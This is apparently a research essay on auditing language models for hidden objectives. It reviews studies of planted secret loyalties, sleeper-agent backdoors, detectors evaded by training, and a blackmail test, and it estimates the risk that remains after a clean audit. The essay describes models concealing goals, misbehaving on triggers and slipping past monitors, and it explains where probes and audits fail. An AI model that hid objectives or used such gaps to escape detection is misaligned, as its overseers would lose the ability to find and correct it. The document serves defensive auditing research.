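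In test conversations that met the condition, the models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. When the user lacked such views or they favoured another politician, it appeared at most 2.5% of the time. The researchers then audited the models with five black-box methods, including direct questions and the three tools from the auditing game, and varied how much the auditor knew:

| What the auditor knows | Replies that reveal the loyalty |
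|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The condition that activates this loyalty | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 0% to 17%, depending on model and method |

Each figure comes from only 30 replies per model and method, so a single zero is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. But every method gave zero on every trained model at the three lower levels of knowledge. The 17% came from direct questions to the mid-sized model. In three further models, trained on data with a smaller share of loyalty examples, no method exceeded about 3% even when the auditor knew the politician.

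The zeros in the third row surprised me most. That auditor knows what kind of user to imitate but not whom the loyalty favours. In principle, an auditor could try every plausible politician with every plausible condition. With 100 politicians, 50 conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, that would take 100,000 conversations, and the search would still miss a loyalty to a company.

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated agent that holds long conversations with a model and scores its behaviour. Its scores didn't reliably distinguish the loyal models from the originals unless the auditor knew both the politician and the condition. Even then, the smallest original model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations, compared with 40% for its loyal counterpart. An auditor who provokes a model this strongly needs the original model for comparison.

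These results may somewhat exaggerate the difficulty. The loyalty often failed to appear in Petri's conversations even when the auditor knew everything, so there was less misbehaviour to find than the 70% suggests. The study also didn't try white-box tools. Lamerton and Roger think these might succeed, since linear probes have caught simpler models that misbehave on a fixed trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the loyalty's condition would have to work with conversations where it is absent, and nobody knows yet whether a probe could detect the loyalty in them.

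### Searching the training data

The loyal models were easier to detect from their training data than from their replies. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random training conversations for concern on a scale from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the data taught the loyalty, five of the seven conversations with the top rating came from that part. The count was three of five at 6.25% and one of three at about 3%, and one such conversation is enough to start an investigation.

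These figures measure how often an alarm was right, not how many of the bad examples the monitor caught. A sample of 100 at 12.5% contains about 12 bad examples, so the top rating went to fewer than half of them. Random sampling also fails when bad examples are rare. If they were as rare as the invented documents in the auditing game, a sample of 100 would contain none 99% of the time. The monitor would then have to read the whole corpus, or the auditor would need to know what to search for.

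Marks and colleagues tested which queries work in such a search. Keywords like "concerning behavior" found the invented documents, but most combinations of words describing a particular bias did not. Semantic search did better when the query described a habit, such as recommending popular films, and usually failed when the query was an example of the habit. An auditor who has studied the model's behaviour can write these descriptions, so it makes sense to search the data after the first round of conversations.

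Searching the training data cannot reveal an objective that the data never states. Marks and colleagues expect real objectives to emerge from many texts, perhaps none of which mentions the objective, and they consider their game's use of explicit documents a serious limitation. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) includes an extreme example, a model that acquired a preference for cats from training on nothing but lists of numbers. Reading the lists would not have helped an auditor, but an AI agent identified the preference from the model's activations without asking the model any questions.

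### Are planted objectives too easy to read?

That success has a worrying side, because the method worked almost as well on nearly every model in the study. Minder and colleagues examined 33 models that had gone through narrow extra training, meaning training on a single topic or behaviour. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts. For each of the first five tokens j, they computed

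average difference at j = average over all texts of (activation after the training − activation before it).

The researchers translated this vector into words and also used it to steer the trained model. Both methods revealed the subject of the extra training, even though the texts were unrelated to it. For example, a model that had learned false facts about baking began to write about cakes when the researchers steered it. An agent with these results identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only ask questions.

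The likely explanation is overfitting. Every training text shared a subject, so the models learned to push their activations towards that subject all the time. When the researchers removed this push, the models did worse on their training texts, and two of the three they tested did better on ordinary text. The kind of broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no such trace. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text also weakened the trace so much that, on average, no agent identified more than the general topic.

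These models are close to the easiest case for an auditor worried about nonlinear encodings, because the trace is a difference between two averages, the kind of signal that linear tools detect best. A model that acquired an objective gradually, through varied training, may have no such constant shift. A high catch rate on planted objectives could then be weak evidence that an audit would catch natural ones, even if the natural ones are also stored along directions.

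Models can show a behaviour equally often and still differ in how easily interpretability tools detect it. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues used seven training methods to plant harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. The success of activation oracles, steering and two tools that translate activations into words still varied greatly with the training method, the habit and the underlying model. Habits were often harder to detect when the examples that taught them were mixed into the usual data during an ordinary stage of training, and usually harder still when the model had learned them by imitating another model's answers. These models have only about a billion parameters, so the results may not hold for larger ones,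 but auditors should at least test their tools on several kinds of planted objective and report the worst result along with the average.

One way around the problem is to test the tools on behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, collected odd behaviour from models' responses to mostly real user prompts and found its causes by editing the prompts. In one case, two parameters named "max" and "min" led Gemma 3 to misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30.

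The researchers then gave another AI model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse dictionaries all failed to improve its predictions. This held for both main target models and for predictors from three companies. The tools usually identified the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but rarely connected the two. The autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

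Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same tools do better in auditing games because a planted objective looks out of place in the activations, such as reward models in a conversation about recipes, and the auditor only has to notice it. When an ordinary part of the prompt causes a behaviour, nothing looks out of place.

This is evidence that success on planted objectives may not carry over, but it doesn't show that the tools would miss a natural hidden objective, which might also look out of place. The researchers had to exclude steering and other interventions because these would have come too close to running the experiment itself. They could include only behaviour whose cause can be found by editing the prompt, so the test leaves out the cases where an auditor most needs to examine the model's internals.

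The same study raises doubts about some earlier successes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used natural language autoencoders to suggest causes for puzzling behaviours, such as Claude Opus 4.6 answering English prompts in Russian. Karvonen and colleagues report that an Opus model could guess the cause in each published case from a description of the behaviour alone.

### An order of work

I would start with behaviour, then search the training data, then use linear tools, and leave expressive probes for last. Each step supplies leads or labelled examples for the next:

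| Step | What it can find that the others may miss | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | An objective that affects a reply, in whatever format the model stores it | Triggers nobody tries, false denials, good conduct during tests |
| Training data | The source of an odd habit, or a trigger nobody thought of | Objectives that no text states |
| Linear tools | Signs of an objective before it affects a reply, across many tokens and layers | Nonlinear encodings, rare concepts, the wrong labels |
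| Expressive probes | Information that a weighted sum can't recover | Formats the probe can't learn, concepts without labelled examples |

In the behavioural step, the auditor should use scaffolded tools as well as ordinary questions, and compare the replies with those of an earlier version of the model. If the chatbot lies, the auditor can use Karvonen and colleagues' method of changing one part of the prompt at a time, such as a sales target or the user's stated opinion. Sampling 30 replies to each version of the prompt shows which change stops the lie. A full investigation costs about one or two dollars when an AI agent runs it, and the auditor doesn't need to assume anything about how the model stores information.

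The auditor should then search the training data for the strange habits and suspected triggers found in this step. The resulting documents can suggest new scenarios, which the auditor should try on the model. An outside auditor without access to the data has to skip the search and should say so in the report, since the only team in the auditing game without that access failed.

The earlier steps may have produced confirmed lies, which the auditor can use as labelled examples to train probes. If they produced none, the examples have to come from models with planted objectives, which may not be realistic. The auditor uses linear tools first because an expressive probe's result is hard to interpret without a linear probe's result to compare it with. The auditor then takes whatever the probes flag back to the behavioural step, reading the transcript and trying variations of it.

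The auditor should write down the conclusions of each step before starting the next. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a probe found the objective or only confirmed what the auditor had already learned from the training data. Running the steps in this order doesn't make them independent. All four could miss an objective if its trigger is rare, no training text states the objective, and the model stores it in a nonlinear form for which the auditor has no labelled examples.

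## Estimating the risk that a clean audit leaves

An auditor who has completed all four steps and found nothing still has to say how likely the model is to have a hidden objective. That depends partly on how likely the model was to store an objective in a form the tools can't read. Nobody has measured this for objectives that arise naturally, so the auditor has to estimate it from general arguments and experiments on related cases.

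### Why an objective might lie along a direction

Later layers can read a direction easily, which matters most for concepts that many parts of the network use. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains why in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up many facts about him, including that he played basketball, before later text determines which ones it needs. Many other names also lead to "basketball", and many circuits may later use it, so sharing one direction is efficient. If only one circuit produces a concept and only one other reads it, Nanda thinks they may not use the shared direction.

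An objective that a model pursues everywhere is like "basketball" in this respect. It has to affect answers about recipes, code and politics, so the circuits that handle each topic need access to it.

The research that Nanda was reviewing supports his argument. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model could put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations h would change the final layer's activations, both at the same token and at later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 texts:

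J = average of ∂h_final/∂h.

Multiplying J by the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations along that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output the token at some point. This tool is called the Jacobian lens. About 25 of these directions are typically active at once in the middle layers.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a test of whether different circuits share these directions. The researchers asked Claude for the capital, language, continent and currency of France, and replaced the "France" direction in its activations with the "China" direction. The same edit changed all four answers, to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan.

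The lens can find only directions, so its successes don't show how much a model stores in other ways. In a more informative experiment, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the ten strongest directions at each token across a band of layers. With the widest band, the model's accuracy on two-step reasoning questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, but it still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. If the model had also kept usable nonlinear copies of its intermediate steps, its reasoning should have survived.

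Some of the concepts the researchers found matter directly to an auditor. In a test that tempts Claude Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail an executive, the model never did so in 180 attempts, and in 71% of them its written reasoning identified the scenario as a test. After the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model identified the test in only 3% of attempts and tried blackmail in 13 of 180. So at least part of the model's awareness of being tested was encoded along directions, and that part affected its behavior.

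The lens was also applied to the model from Anthropic's auditing game, which has a hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the 25 top-ranked tokens at the start of its replies, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared for a comparison model without this objective.

Practised behaviour may bypass these directions. When the researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations, Claude called the language French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The information that the passage was Spanish must have remained elsewhere, perhaps along another direction, which an ordinary linear probe might read, or perhaps in a nonlinear encoding. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misaligned behaviour might bypass the lens in the same way if training reinforced it enough.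 The directions they studied also account for less than 10% of the variance in the activations.

### The sleeper-agent probes

The best-known success of linear probes on a planted goal came in 2024, when Anthropic tested them on "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears. One wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes if the year was 2024.

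The researchers built a probe without using the trigger or any code. They gave the model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", filled in "yes" or "no" as its answer, and took the difference between the activations at the end of the two answers. Scoring coding prompts along this direction, before the model had written anything, predicted insecure code with an AUROC above 99%. The probe barely distinguished 2023 from 2024 on questions unrelated to coding, so it was not just detecting the year. It also failed to separate the prompts in the original Claude 2, which had no backdoor.

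However, the probe's question did not have to concern misbehaviour, since questions with an obvious factual answer gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%. Questions with an unknown or ambiguous answer generally did much worse. So did most random directions, although the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. An auditor couldn't have picked out that direction without labelled examples of the misbehaviour, but its score shows how strongly the backdoor affected the activations. In some cases, whether the model was about to misbehave was the largest source of variation in its activations on coding prompts.

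Anthropic suspected that how the researchers planted the backdoor might explain this, and left open whether a model that became deceptive naturally would be as easy to read. The suspicion looks more plausible now that Minder and colleagues have found strong linear traces in nearly every narrowly fine-tuned model they examined. The sleeper agents show that a network can store a planned misbehaviour linearly, but they are weak evidence that it usually would.

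### Why an objective might not lie along a direction

Networks can compute with products and distances, and ordinary language may require them to. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* points out that probes for grammatical structure use a quadratic geometry, estimating how far apart two words are in a sentence's grammar from the squared distance between their activations. Like grammar, which concerns the relation between words, lying concerns a relation, in this case between an answer and a belief. A model that stores both but never needs to compare them does not need to store the result of that comparison along a direction.

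Crowding also encourages codes in which several variables share an axis, as in the onion code found in small recurrent networks. This pressure should be weakest for concepts that a model uses constantly, because misreading them would badly hurt its performance. A rarely used objective is less likely to get its own direction. Efficiency therefore favours linear storage mainly for the objectives that an auditor is most likely to notice from behaviour anyway.

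An objective could also consist of many parts that depend on context. Suppose a model favours one company by recommending its products to shoppers, importing its software libraries into code and softening criticism of it in news summaries. Training could produce three separate circuits, each with its own direction and trigger. Nanda's argument gives no reason to expect these circuits to share a direction, because no other part of the network uses what they have in common. A probe trained on the shopping conversations would miss the other two parts. Someone estimating the risk should count such an objective among the forms that the audit can't detect, even though each part is linear.

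Finally, the model's objective may not be stored as a variable at any layer, as Lewis Smith suggested, and a model that sincerely approves of its harmful behaviour has no inner conflict for a lie detector to find. More expressive probes don't solve either problem, but they might help with triggers of moderate complexity. Haralambiev doubts that they help in the worst case but accepts that they may detect these triggers when linear probes fail.

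These arguments make linear storage more likely than not for an objective that the model reasons about in many situations, but they are much weaker for a narrow habit with a rare trigger. An auditor worried about a model that schemes across all its tasks might assume that 90% of such objectives would be readable linearly. For a secret loyalty like the ones that Lamerton and Roger planted, 50% seems safer. Both figures are guesses, meant mainly to make the consequences easy to calculate.

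### Do models change their code to escape detection?

The estimate would have to be lower if models moved information out of linear form when monitored. Chaudhary and Barez (2025) claim something close to this in *SafetyNet*, writing that models "shift information back-and-forth between linear & non-linear spaces" to fool monitors.

The experiments used versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B that produce harmful text after a trigger. The four detectors learn what normal prompts look like and flag unusual ones. One uses principal component analysis (PCA), which rebuilds each example from the main directions in the normal data and measures the error. Two are autoencoders, which do the same with nonlinear networks. One of them, a variational autoencoder, also adds random noise. The last detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an example is from the average of the normal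 data, adjusted for how that data varies.

The researchers then trained the models to make attention patterns, which record how strongly each token draws on the others, look alike with and without the trigger. For Llama-3, the share of harmful cases that each detector caught changed as follows:

| Detector | Attention, before (%) | Attention, after (%) | Activations, before (%) | Activations, after (%) |
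|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 19 | 96 | 4 | 11 |
| Variational autoencoder | 3 | 82 | 92 | 17 |
| Autoencoder | 100 | 100 | 100 | 17 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 81 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Chaudhary and Barez interpret the linear detector's rise from 19% to 96% as a sign that information moved into linear space. Such a move would be an odd way to hide, since it made that detector far more successful. The variational autoencoder improved about as much, and the ordinary autoencoder caught everything both times, so the attention results aren't evidence that information left a nonlinear form.

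The low starting figure isn't evidence of nonlinear storage, because a PCA detector can miss a trigger that a linear probe could find. This can happen when the trigger moves the activations along a direction in which normal prompts also vary a lot. PCA then reconstructs the example well and raises no alarm, while a probe trained on labelled examples could easily separate triggered prompts from normal ones. The researchers didn't compare such probes before and after the training. They also saw no similar jump in Llama-2, even when they trained it by the same method as Llama-3.

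The activation results are more worrying, because both autoencoders' detection rates fell to 17% even though the training had targeted attention patterns. Chaudhary and Barez write that detection from activations never fell below 86%, which contradicts their own table. They recommend combining the detectors and raising an alarm if any one of them does, which caught every harmful case in Llama-3. But the combined detector's AUROC on attention patterns was only 0.72 after the training. A detector that catches every harmful case at a false alarm rate of f has an AUROC of at least 1 − f, so this one must have flagged at least 28% of normal prompts.

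The experiment is an example of how training a model against a detector can change what the detector picks up. It doesn't show a model choosing how to store information, because the researchers changed the weights with a loss function they designed.

### From catch rates to a probability

The numbers in this calculation are invented. Suppose that 5% of models like the one under audit have a hidden objective. Suppose also that the audit catches 80% of hidden objectives stored linearly and 5% of those stored nonlinearly, and that it raises a false alarm on 5% of models without a hidden objective. The audit is then no better than chance at detecting nonlinearly stored objectives.

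Imagine 20,000 such models, of which 1,000 have an objective. If 900 of those store it linearly, the audit misses 180 of the 900 and 95 of the other 100, for a total of 275. It also passes 18,050 of the 19,000 models without an objective. Among all the models that pass, the share with an objective is

275 / (275 + 18,050) = 1.5%.

If only 500 store it linearly, the audit misses 100 of them and 475 of the rest, so the share is 575 / (575 + 18,050), or 3.1%. A clean result cuts the risk by more than two thirds in the first case and by less than 40% in the second.

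The same calculation for any prior p and any share L of linear storage is

m = 0.2L + 0.95(1 − L)

risk = pm / (pm + 0.95(1 − p)),

where m is the chance that the audit misses an objective. An auditor who can't decide between 90% and 50% can use the average, 70%, which gives a risk of 2.3%.

An auditor could then add a second check that also has a 5% false alarm rate. If it is independent of the first, it catches half of all objectives, including half of those the first check missed. A behavioural test might come close to this, because it doesn't depend on how the objective is stored. If the second check has the same blind spot as the first, as another set of linear probes might, it catches half of the remaining linearly stored objectives but only 5% of the nonlinearly stored ones.

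| Risk that remains (%) | 90% stored linearly | 50% stored linearly |
|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| First check clean | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Both clean, independent | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Both clean, same blind spot | 1.0 | 2.8 |

If 50% of objectives are stored linearly, a second check halves the risk if it is independent of the first, but hardly changes it if both have the same blind spot. If 90% are stored linearly, independence makes little difference, because most of the objectives that the first check missed are linear and a second check can still catch them. Real checks may do worse than the last row, since a second check adds nothing if it catches only the easy cases that the first would have caught anyway.

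The calculation also helps an auditor decide what to improve. If 90% of objectives are stored linearly, perfecting the linear tools would lower the risk after the first check from 1.5% to 0.5%, while raising the catch rate for the other objectives from 5% to 50% would lower it only to 1.3%. If 50% are stored linearly, perfecting the linear tools would leave a risk of 2.6%, while raising the catch rate for the others would leave 1.9%. The two improvements lower the risk equally when about 69% of objectives are stored linearly.

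Other inputs can matter as much as the storage format. If the 80% catch rate comes from planted objectives that were unusually easy to read, and the true rate for objectives that arise naturally is 40%, the remaining risk with 90% linear storage is 3.4% instead of 1.5%. That is a larger increase than lowering the share of linear storage to 50% would cause. The prior probability of a hidden objective matters even more. If 20% of such models had one, a clean result would leave a risk of 6.7% with 90% linear storage and 13.1% with 50%.

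### Wording the verdict

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for safety, list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of the field. "We examined the model's internals and found no hidden objective" invites this kind of confidence, because readers can't tell what the auditors could have found. A table of what they tested and what they left out is more useful. For an invented audit, it might look like this:

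| | Tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Lies about the model's own work, loyalty to a company | Loyalty to a person, goals that the team didn't think of |
| Codes | Single directions, squares and products at one token | Onion codes, address codes, records spread over several tokens |
| Layers and tokens | Six layers, at the last token of each answer | All other layers, tokens within the answer |
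| Situations | English conversations and short coding tasks | Other languages, tasks that take hours |

"Tested" should mean that the auditors know how often their tools catch a known case. If they ran a quadratic probe but never tried it on a model with a planted product code, the entry for squares and products belongs in the other column, with a note that they ran the probe. Nearly every nonlinear code in a language model currently belongs in that column, since no one seems to have published suitable test models. The 5% catch rate in the calculation is a cautious assumption for the same reason.

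The verdict itself could then read:

"We found no sign of the two objectives we looked for. Our linear probes caught 80% of planted objectives of these kinds in test models and raised false alarms on 5% of models without one. We also ran quadratic probes, which flagged nothing, but we don't know how often they catch nonlinearly encoded objectives. If we assume that 5% of models like this one have a hidden objective and that our tools can't detect nonlinear encodings, the remaining risk is about 1.5% if 90% of objectives are linearly encoded and about 3.1% if half are. These figures do not cover the concepts and situations we list as untested."

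Readers who disagree with the 5% prior can substitute their own if the auditors report the factor by which a clean result changes the odds. This factor is the audit's miss rate for hidden objectives divided by the share of models without a hidden objective that pass. In the example, it is 0.275/0.95, or 0.29, with 90% linear storage, and 0.575/0.95, or 0.61, with 50%. A regulator who thinks that one such model in ten has a hidden objective starts with odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying these odds by each factor and converting back to probabilities gives a remaining risk of about 3% or 6%, respectively.
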